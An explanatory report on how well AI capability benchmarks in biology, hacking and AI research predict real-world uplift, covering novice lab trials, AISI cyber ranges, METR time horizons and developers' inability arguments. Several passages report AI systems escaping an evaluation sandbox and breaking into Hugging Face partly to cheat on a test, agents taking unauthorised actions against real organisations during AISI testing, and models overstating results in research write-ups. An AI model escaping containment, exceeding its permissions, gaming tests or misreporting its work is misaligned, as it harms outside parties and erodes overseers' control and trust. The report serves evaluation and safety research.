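A model's scores on some tests help to predict its scores on others, but a biological attack would require people to do practical work. When researchers measured how well beginners do such work with a model's help, the models helped them far less than many experts had expected from the test scores.

### The scores that caused concern

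The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) tests knowledge of how to solve problems that come up in difficult laboratory procedures. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the Center for AI Safety published it in 2025. Each question comes with several statements, and the test-taker must pick all the true ones and no false ones. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions from their own areas, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent. Compared with each expert on questions from that expert's specialties, o3 outscored 94 per cent of them.

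Scores have risen since. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in June 2026, scored about 54 per cent on VCT and beat every human expert on each of four knowledge tests (SecureBio, *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*). GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61 per cent, excluding questions it refused (SecureBio, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). It did equally well on a newer version of VCT that is harder to pass with shortcuts, so the flaws that inflate scores on some multiple-choice biology tests probably don't explain its result.

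Models also do well on longer tasks. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on work that combines biology with software, and the best agents match or exceed human experts. In one physical test, a model wrote and ran instructions that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA.

A model's scores on biology tests don't show what a beginner could do in a laboratory with its help. Experts write the test questions in technical language and include the relevant details. A beginner has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it to the model, judge whether the advice makes sense, and carry it out by hand.

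### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran with beginners in the summer of 2025. Active Site recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. After giving everyone four hours of training in using language models, it randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The models ran without their usual safety filters.

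Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, so they had to find methods and choose materials themselves. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

Five tasks used a virus that cannot replicate by itself to model parts of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues decided in advance that the main outcome would be success at all three tasks at the core of this process, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models managed this (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The P value was 0.759, which means that if models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to models about three-quarters of the time.

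Active Site published the success rates for the separate tasks in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

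The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells was closest to significance (P = 0.059), and people with models succeeded at that task about six days sooner. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference on this task was significant, with 80 per cent of those with models succeeding against 62.5 per cent of those without. This result is weaker evidence than it appears, because it is one of several comparisons and access to a model may have affected who kept attending.

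Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of these, a larger share of the group with models than of the other group completed the step. This suggests that models helped people to get started and to get further, although the 21 results are not independent, since nobody reaches a later step without completing the earlier ones.

### Why nine completions leave so much open

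Success with models was 0.79 times as common as success without them, but only nine people completed the core tasks. When successes are rare, the standard error of the logarithm of such a ratio is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{a} + \frac{1}{b}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of successes in the two groups. With four and five successes, it is 0.67, so the true ratio could be nearly four times larger or smaller than the one observed. By a more exact method, Hong and colleagues put the 95 per cent interval at 0.24 to 2.62. The models might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. With ten times as many participants and the same success rates, the uncertainty would have shrunk to a factor of about 1.5 either way.

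The researchers had planned for many more successes. They had assumed that 18.8 per cent of people would complete the core tasks without models and 40.4 per cent with them, and 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect that difference. But only 6.6 per cent of the internet group completed the tasks. At that rate, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completions to about 12 per cent.

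Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of some benefit at 85.5 per cent. This analysis was not part of the original plan. It also assumes that results on one task are informative about the others, so that growing cells, where many people succeeded, can make up for the tasks where few did. If that assumption holds, the trial's results make a fivefold uplift very unlikely, but a doubling remains possible.

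### Large gains on computer-based tasks

Another study from February 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), gave a very different impression. The company Scale AI and SecureBio compared how people performed with the internet alone and with the internet plus language models, on eight sets of biology tasks that can be done at a computer. Ten participants without a scientific background answered written questions, alternating between the two conditions. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long task each under one condition, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

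Models raised the novices' accuracy about three and a half times, from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. Zhang and colleagues describe assisted novices as 4.16 times more accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer. On VCT, novices scored 5.1 per cent without models and 27.7 per cent with them, while experts scored 22.2 per cent. Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert results.

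The clearest exception was a long virology task on which novices scored 58.2 per cent without models and 53.4 per cent with them. Everyone doing this task had received the research paper it was based on. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed much of the models' advantage, because participants no longer had to find the key source. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes the result less reliable.

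The study was small, and some participants had experience writing prompts or evaluating models. A few also found questions from two of the tests online. But the improvement appeared on seven of the eight sets of tasks, and its size makes chance an unlikely explanation.

### How both results can be true

Participants in both studies used models of the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, so better models can't explain the difference. Part of the difference comes from how the two teams reported their results. In the laboratory study, the ratio between success rates for growing cells was 1.25, which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.8. That is still far below the other study's 4.16, even though growing cells was the core task with the most favourable result.

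A more important reason is that a computer-based task ends with an answer, which a model can supply in full. About 80 per cent of the assisted novices in Zhang and colleagues' study reported getting direct answers to key questions. In a laboratory, someone who has the right answer still has to carry out the work correctly. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because people learn some manual skills more easily by watching. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two studies, also suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

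But a lack of practical skill was not the only obstacle. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that SecureBio and the research institute RAND re-examined the participants' conversations with the models. In one step of assembling DNA, people only have to choose the right pieces from a list and a suitable way to join them, which takes no manual skill. Of the 60 people with models who requested any materials, Hong and colleagues had counted 56 as requesting the right ones. Only 12 then succeeded, so it looked as if nearly all the failures happened during the hands-on lab work.

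Many of the 56, however, had requested wrong pieces along with the right ones. Rodriguez and colleagues used the laboratory notebooks to check what people had put into their last attempt. Twenty-seven of the 60 had used a wrong combination, and another four the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, whose attempts could have worked, 12 (41 per cent) succeeded. Those who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers, so the others might not have reached 41 per cent with better advice. Still, about half of the 60 had effectively failed before their manual skill mattered, and the models had often given wrong advice.

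Hong and colleagues chose the models partly for their scores on VCT and a test of planning DNA assembly. The models did well when experts wrote the questions, but they failed to generalise to beginners' prompts, often giving bad advice when beginners described a similar problem in their own words. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models handled poor prompts much worse than 2026 models do.

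### What forecasters expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. The group consisted of 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, gives the median predictions for success at all three core tasks.

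| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Virologists were furthest from the actual rates, mainly because they greatly overestimated how many beginners would manage the work. Their two medians imply that models would raise the success rate by a third, which is closer to the pooled estimate of 1.42 times than the doubling implied by the superforecasters. There were only 17 virologists, so this closer match may be due to chance.

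Learning the result changed most forecasters' views of the danger only a little. Parry and colleagues had also asked them for the probability that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or a trillion dollars of damage. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Parry and colleagues then asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25 per cent succeeded with models and 5 per cent without, and the median estimate was 0.7 per cent. So forecasters considered this kind of trial relevant to the risk, but did not think a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would make an outbreak five times as likely.

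### Would newer models help more?

The trial's participants used mid-2025 models and had access to GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and they expect that future trials could show greater uplift. This is good evidence that the models' advice has improved, but weaker evidence that beginners would complete more laboratory tasks, because the analysis did not test beginners using the improved advice in a laboratory.

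The forecasters expected slow progress. After learning the 2025 result, they predicted that 7 per cent of people with access to models would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11 per cent in 2030. Active Site intends to repeat the trial.

Some newer tests use problems closer to everyday laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks on interpreting raw experimental data. The company argues that tests built from images and charts in scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of real results, since scientists select those images for publication.

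*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tests agents on decisions from real drug-discovery and genomics projects. An agent sees the evidence available at some point in a project and decides what to do next. The researchers mark its choice against 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory actually decided. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8 per cent of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5 per cent. There were only 20 tasks, each agent tried each one once, and a laboratory's decision is not always the only good one.

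The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge to choose the next experiment. An experienced scientist might give such a hint without thinking, but a beginner probably wouldn't know one was needed.

### Are novices the wrong people to study?

*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that how much a model helps novices is probably the wrong measure for the most extreme risks, because experts would reach dangerous abilities first and could do more with them. On this view, a model could be useful to a trained biologist before it makes novices dangerous. The counterargument is that novices far outnumber experts, so even a small rise in their success rate could add many capable people. The two groups matter for different threats, so results for one can't replace results for the other.

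Researchers also disagree about how long inexperience will protect against misuse. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that people wrongly treat all unwritten laboratory know-how as one obstacle. They estimate that beginners can learn basic manual techniques in weeks without supervision but need years to learn to diagnose unfamiliar failures. The trial gives this some support. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard to learn without a mentor, but 55 per cent of the internet group succeeded. Success rates on the other core tasks were low, which shows that eight weeks were not enough for most participants to learn them.

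The published evidence on experts comes mainly from written plans and computer work. In Anthropic's trials of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctoral-level training but no weapons expertise worked on hazardous scenarios. *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary, reports that graders found no plan that the model had greatly improved and that someone could credibly carry out. *Section 2* of the same summary reports a separate trial on virology procedures, in which participants made an average of 4.3 critical errors with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. Participants did better with the older Opus than with the newer one, so differences of about one error may be noise.

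Anthropic ran a similar exercise for Mythos 5.2 (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). Expert teams had 16 hours for one of two scenarios, and 27 of the 32 participants said they could not have done the task in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at reviewing research and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

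These figures suggest large time savings for experts, but they are partly based on people's own estimates of what they could have done without help. Such estimates may be unreliable. In the Active Site trial, participants with models came to think them less helpful as the weeks passed, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped. An uplift study that used expert teams and checked whether their plans worked would be a stronger test.

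Expert trials matter more now that Anthropic assumes its models can help people with basic technical training. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* urges the company to run more evaluations with human participants. Anthropic wrote in the system card for *Claude Fable 5* that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

### Does a trial understate or overstate the help?

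Users may not have got all the help the models could give. In the Active Site trial, 40 per cent of participants with access to models never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model diagnose a failed experiment. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the best model alone scored 49.2 per cent on a molecular biology test, while novices using models scored 25.3 per cent.

Hong and colleagues found no significant link between how much people used the models and whether they managed to grow cells. But people who are struggling may ask more questions, which could hide a benefit from more skilful use. Giving people longer training in using the models would test for that benefit better than counting prompts.

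Other features of the trial could have made the models seem less useful than they would be to an attacker. Participants had only eight weeks, could work only during the sessions, and had no software designed to connect the models to laboratory work. In other ways the work was easier than a real project, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and let people complete the tasks separately rather than as one continuous process. That probably raised success rates in both groups, but nobody knows whether it raised or lowered the difference between them.

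Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, writes for METR that researchers don't yet know whether such trials overstate or understate real effects. He suggests running them about twice a year to check what benchmark scores mean, and using benchmarks for the models released in between. The trial cost 1.9 million dollars, which is within the range of what two leading biology benchmarks cost, but setting it up took a team of four more than a year, and companies launched four leading models while it was running. Checking what benchmark scores mean would take several trials, because one trial can't show how much uplift rises when a model's VCT score goes from 44 to 61 per cent.

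## Do scores on hacking and AI-research tests carry over to real work?

Hacking and AI research happen almost entirely on computers, so a model can do the work itself instead of advising a beginner. Evaluators can also give it something close to the whole job, which they can't safely do when the job involves a biological virus. Tests of hacking and AI research are therefore closer to real work than biology tests are, and for hacking there is also some evidence from real attacks.

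### From puzzles to company networks

Evaluators began with capture-the-flag puzzles, and models soon solved most of them. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) quotes David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, whose agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. By late 2025, Slater's team considered those tests "totally saturated". AISI's expert-level puzzles remained difficult for a little longer. According to gentic.news, GPT-5.4 solved 52.4 per cent of them, Claude Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent and GPT-5.5 71.4 per cent.

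A model's high score on old software flaws can be a poor guide to its performance on new ones. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, reports that the model scored 100 per cent on the ExploitBench benchmark but 39.0 per cent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The model may have remembered some of the older flaws, or the newer ones may be harder. Either way, the first score alone would have greatly overstated the model's ability against recently discovered flaws.

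AISI's simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges, require a model to take many steps in the right order. One of them, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network with a deliberately planted way in. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version succeeded in six. That version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed, in three of ten attempts. Six successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 26 to 88 per cent, so the improvement from three to six could be due to chance.

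Long tests can reveal large differences between models that look similar on short ones. On Irregular's short network attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 100 per cent. On Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run that finished.

Part of the explanation may be that small differences multiply over many steps. Suppose an attack has 32 independent steps and a model can't recover from a failed one. A model that succeeds at each step 94 per cent of the time will complete the whole attack in 14 per cent of its attempts (0.94³²), while one that succeeds 99 per cent of the time will complete it in 72 per cent. Real agents can often retry a failed step, which weakens the effect. The two models may also differ in a skill that the short tests left out. AISI reported that both Astra models did original security research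 on Zero Energy, forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools. It had not seen this on its ranges before.

### The Zero Energy result

The AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy test network, and expected it to remain difficult for much longer than it did. AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models had succeeded the first time it used the network. Constantin (2026) gives the times and costs in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

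| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The five hours in the headline refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which puts its success rate on this network above 78 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. This is the same calculation that gives an upper bound after a series of failures, applied to successes. But every run attacked the same network, so the variance formulas treat them as twelve runs of a single item. More runs would not show how much success varies from one network to another. Any claim about other networks has to be based on their similarity to Zero Energy.

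Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several differences between Zero Energy and a real company. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders and responding to them, so the test doesn't show whether the models could avoid detection or keep their access once someone noticed them. In Irregular's short tests, GPT-6 Astra was only one percentage point better at evasion than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the gap between the two models might be much smaller against an alert security team than it was on Zero Energy.

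A set-up error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but AISI says they effectively started as an attacker who already had a foothold in the network. The result is therefore better evidence that the models can move through a network than that they can break into one. AISI plans to test the two abilities separately, starting some runs outside the network and others from a foothold.

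AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so a member of the public using GPT-6.2 Astra would face protections that the tested model didn't have. The result applies more directly to the approved security users who receive a version with fewer refusals, and to anyone who gets around the safeguards.

Other differences may have made the task harder. The models had no internet access, and the network was smaller than most companies', with no cloud systems or real users. Thesis9 points out that a small network has fewer ways in but also less to search. Nobody can tell from these differences whether a real company would be easier or harder to attack. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" and warns that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts.

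A ranking of models may also depend on their scaffolds. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on a defended network, giving each an attacking computer but no supporting software in order to measure the models alone. Only Claude Mythos reached the end. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that adding inexpensive software undid the ranking. Attackers can add software too, so a ranking of models tested alone may not show which ones are most useful to them.

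AISI thinks the Zero Energy result supports OpenAI's Critical rating, because the models devised and carried out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. The support is somewhat weaker because the rating refers to complete attacks, and here there were no defenders and the foothold was accidental. The result still supports the rating because nobody had planted a route for the models to find.

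### Evidence from real attacks

On 24 November 2026, a week before AISI published its result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The NCSC found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel. It thought good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

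In AISI's test, both Astra models compromised Zero Energy even though it followed many standard security practices. The NCSC's account seems hard to reconcile with that result, but it doesn't show that the test exaggerated what the Astra models can do. AISI tested two of the strongest models in existence without their cyber safeguards, while many of the attackers used cheaper models. The account doesn't confirm the result either, because the attacks it describes required much less skill.

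Even if investigators knew which model each attacker had used, they could not validate a test score from reports of attacks alone. A score is the share of attempts that succeed, and nobody knows how many real attacks fail unnoticed. If reported break-ins rise from 100 to 200 a month, attackers may have become twice as successful, or they may have made twice as many attempts. The second explanation is quite plausible because automation would make attempts easier. Reports also cover only detected attacks, which are probably the clumsier ones.

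Attackers' choices also distort the evidence. An attacker who can get in through an old, unpatched flaw has no reason to do original research, even if the model could do it. A lack of novel attacks is therefore weak evidence that models can't produce them. The NCSC's account is more useful as evidence against the claim that hacking scores have no connection with practical harm.

An accident in July 2026 provided stronger evidence that hacking skill carries over to real systems. According to CSIS, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment during an internal hacking evaluation and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company, partly to get information that would help them cheat on the test. Investigators knew which company's models were responsible, and the target was a working business rather than a simulation. But a single success doesn't establish a success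 rate. OpenAI has also said that GPT-6 Astra was not involved, so the incident can't confirm that model's scores.

Defensive work allows a safer comparison, because the owner of a system can invite models to search it for flaws. The AI Security Institute spent two weeks using several leading models to look for security mistakes in a test copy of its own research platform. The exercise uncovered several real problems, which staff fixed. Engineers and security specialists worked with the models throughout, so the exercise shows what people and models can find together more than what a model would find alone, which is what the network tests measure.

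CSIS suggests why hacking tests might carry over to real work better than biology tests do. Hacking takes place entirely on computers, and developers can easily check whether code works, so they can train models heavily on the relevant skills. As a result, the test, the training and the real task are unusually alike.

### The price of realism

Making a hacking test more like a real attack makes it more informative, but also gives the model more opportunity to do real damage. The AI Security Institute (AISI) learned this in July 2026, after giving agents a hacking problem in 122 runs across several models. Some safety filters were disabled, and the agents had access to the open internet, as real attackers do. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in ten of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

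AISI's security team discovered the problem after noticing unusual data transfers out of the institute's systems, and contained it within about an hour. According to CyberScoop, AISI accepted that its design choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour. The institute had not anticipated how far the agents would go.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest hacking tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, which AISI published on 1 October 2026, describes the changes it made before restarting most of its work. AISI tightened control of internet access, began monitoring evaluations while they ran, and reconsidered the design of the tests and their environments.

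An agent contained without internet access may fail a test it could have passed by looking up a recent flaw or downloading a tool, as an attacker could. A success offline is at least as impressive as one online, because the agent had less help. The lack of internet access therefore did little to weaken the Zero Energy result for the Astra models, which succeeded offline, but it is another reason not to treat GPT-5.6 Sol's failures as a limit on its ability. CSIS argues that safe tests should not try to reproduce real crises or military systems perfectly, and that evaluators should report what their tests leave out.

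### AI research with checkable answers

In AI research, the corresponding question is whether a model that does well on programming tasks can also do research. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, is the best-known measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it works. METR first estimates how long an expert needs for each task. It then fits a curve that relates this time to the model's chance of success, which can be written as

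$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the expert's time, $h$ is the model's time horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is one-half. Suppose a model has a horizon of 27 hours and $\beta$ is 1. It would complete 90 per cent of three-hour tasks, but only a third of tasks that take an expert 54 hours. A 27-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can be trusted with any job that takes a person 27 hours.

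Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, they usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

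The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. METR calculates an expert's time from successful attempts and treats it as exact, although for some tasks few people tried or nobody succeeded. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with this uncertainty included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, every model's horizon is wrong by that factor too, so the growth rate doesn't change. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR used stronger experts for the harder tasks, which would affect the growth rate by making those tasks look shorter than they are for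 a typical expert.

### Research without an answer key

The time horizon and its growth rate describe tasks whose results evaluators can check. METR also tried tasks that require more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so these failures may not last.

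Scores on such tasks again depend on who marks them. METR's employees are well qualified because they know what kind of evaluation would help their work, but they may share preferences that other researchers don't have. A programming task with an answer key avoids this problem, but it doesn't test the decision about what is worth doing.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed and the models had not seen. Despite experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

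Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they already knew of the human method, so their results can't show how much of the improvement came from better research ability and how much from that knowledge. This problem will recur, because a recent discovery can cleanly test invention only in models trained before it became known. A single method is also a small sample, and the same models might have come closer to a different human invention.

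Kirgis and colleagues separated engineering from judgement in a different way in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents two research questions that people had already studied in unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Both projects would have passed a test that measured only whether the agents could write and run the necessary code. The sample is again very small, and the original authors may have judged the agents' work partly by how closely it resembled their own.

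These findings suggest that models' scores on checkable tasks overstate how well they would do the rest of a researcher's job. A likely reason is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful outputs. According to Newsroom America, it has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to use when success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Such work is hard to test for the same reason, so the skills that dominate the tests are likely to be the ones on which models have improved most.

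However, the models did poorly on Epoch AI's test even though it could measure how well each new training method worked, so a checkable result is not enough by itself. The cost and speed of feedback may matter too. On a simulated network, an agent finds out almost at once whether a step worked and can try another. An experiment on a training method may take much longer and cost much more, so the agent can try fewer ideas and must choose them better. This would explain why models could do original research on Zero Energy but fail to match a human training method. The comparison is uneven, though, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed both tests and the Astra models that solved Zero Energy are newer.

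### Measuring a company's rate of progress

Even a perfect set of research tasks would not show how much AI speeds up a laboratory. Suppose half of a project's time goes on engineering and half on decisions and waiting for experiments. If AI makes the engineering ten times faster and changes nothing else, the project takes 55 per cent as long, a speed-up of only 1.8 times. Even instant engineering would only double the speed. On the other hand, faster engineering lets researchers try many more ideas, which could make up for some poor judgement about which ideas are good.

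Researchers could measure the speed-up with a trial that compares work done with and without AI, but such trials have become hard to run. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes developers withholding some tasks from a trial because they expected AI to speed them up. This removes the tasks on which AI would have helped most, so the trial underestimates its effect. Many developers also have agents working on several tasks at once, which makes it unclear how much time to count for each. METR began looking for other evidence, such as records of what coding agents do.

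METR got more direct evidence from Anthropic, which gave it data on training methods and computing use, scores for unreleased models, the company's own estimates of the speed-up, and interviews with staff. From these, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

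The unreleased models make it much harder to argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Mowshowitz observes that someone who looked only at released models could make that argument.

Developers' internal data can be hard to check and interpret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders can't check the main basis for the conclusion as a result. METR also says much of the removed evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it.

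The width of the estimate matters because Anthropic has set a threshold close to the estimate's centre. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company's safety policy sets two conditions for meeting the threshold: progress must be twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and there must be a plausible link between the acceleration and AI. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version, interprets the published report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones.

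METR's estimate also depends on the kind of test it was meant to supplement. It measures progress on well-specified tasks, and Mowshowitz notes that the published case centres on an index of model capabilities. If models' scores on such tasks are rising faster than their ability to choose good research questions, the quality of their research may be improving by much less than a factor of two.

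## What may a developer or regulator conclude from an evaluation?

Developers usually justify releasing a model with an argument from inability: the model failed a set of proxy tasks, a model that fails them can't do the dangerous task they stand in for, and so the risk is low. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, find that the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind rely on this argument. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks for each, and try to get the model to do them. If it succeeds, the developer must act, for example by withholding the model. Otherwise the developer assumes the model is safe to release, often without stating or defending that assumption.

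The second step, from failing the proxy to being unable to do the dangerous task, holds only if success at the proxy is necessary for success at the dangerous task. It fails if the model can do the dangerous task another way. Success at the proxy doesn't have to be sufficient, so a model that passes may still be unable to do the dangerous task.

### What the argument assumes

Barnett and Thiergart identify three assumptions for existing models and consider how well a developer could justify each one, both for misuse by people and for harm by a model acting on its own.

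| Assumption | Misuse by people | A model acting on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm | Possible, if they can find every route that attackers could find | Much harder, because a model may notice routes that people miss |
| A model that fails the proxy can't do the dangerous task | Possible, with expert knowledge of the threat | Unclear how |
| Evaluators have brought out the model's relevant abilities | Possible, if they have better access to the model than attackers do | Unclear how |

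Misuse is easier to evaluate because evaluators only have to draw out more of the model's capabilities than attackers can. To evaluate the risk of a model acting on its own, evaluators would have to find nearly everything it can do.

Developers also decide whether it is safe to train the next model by testing for precursor capabilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. This works only if the dangerous capability can't develop without the precursor, and if it appears long enough afterwards for a test to be run in between. Barnett and Thiergart think no one can rigorously justify either assumption at present. They are more hopeful that evaluators could track what goes into new models, such as data and computing power, if developers reported it honestly.

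Under one proposal, regulators would require developers to publish their assumptions and justify each one, so that outside experts could review them. Development would stop if a test revealed unacceptable danger or if the justifications were inadequate. A developer could therefore have to stop even if tests found no unacceptable danger, because it had not adequately defended its argument that the model is incapable of causing serious harm.

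### Routes that avoid the proxy

A model can cause a harmful outcome without using the skill that an evaluation treats as a proxy for it. In CVE-Bench, some models overloaded a server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. A stricter grading program would have recorded a failure, and anyone who concluded from that result that the models couldn't stop the server would have been wrong.

If $A$ is success by a route that requires the proxy skill and $B$ is success by any other route, then

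$$P(\text{dangerous task}) \le P(A) + P(B)$$

More trials of the proxy can lower the estimate of $P(A)$ but not of $P(B)$, because even thousands of failed attempts at the proxy provide no information about routes it doesn't test.

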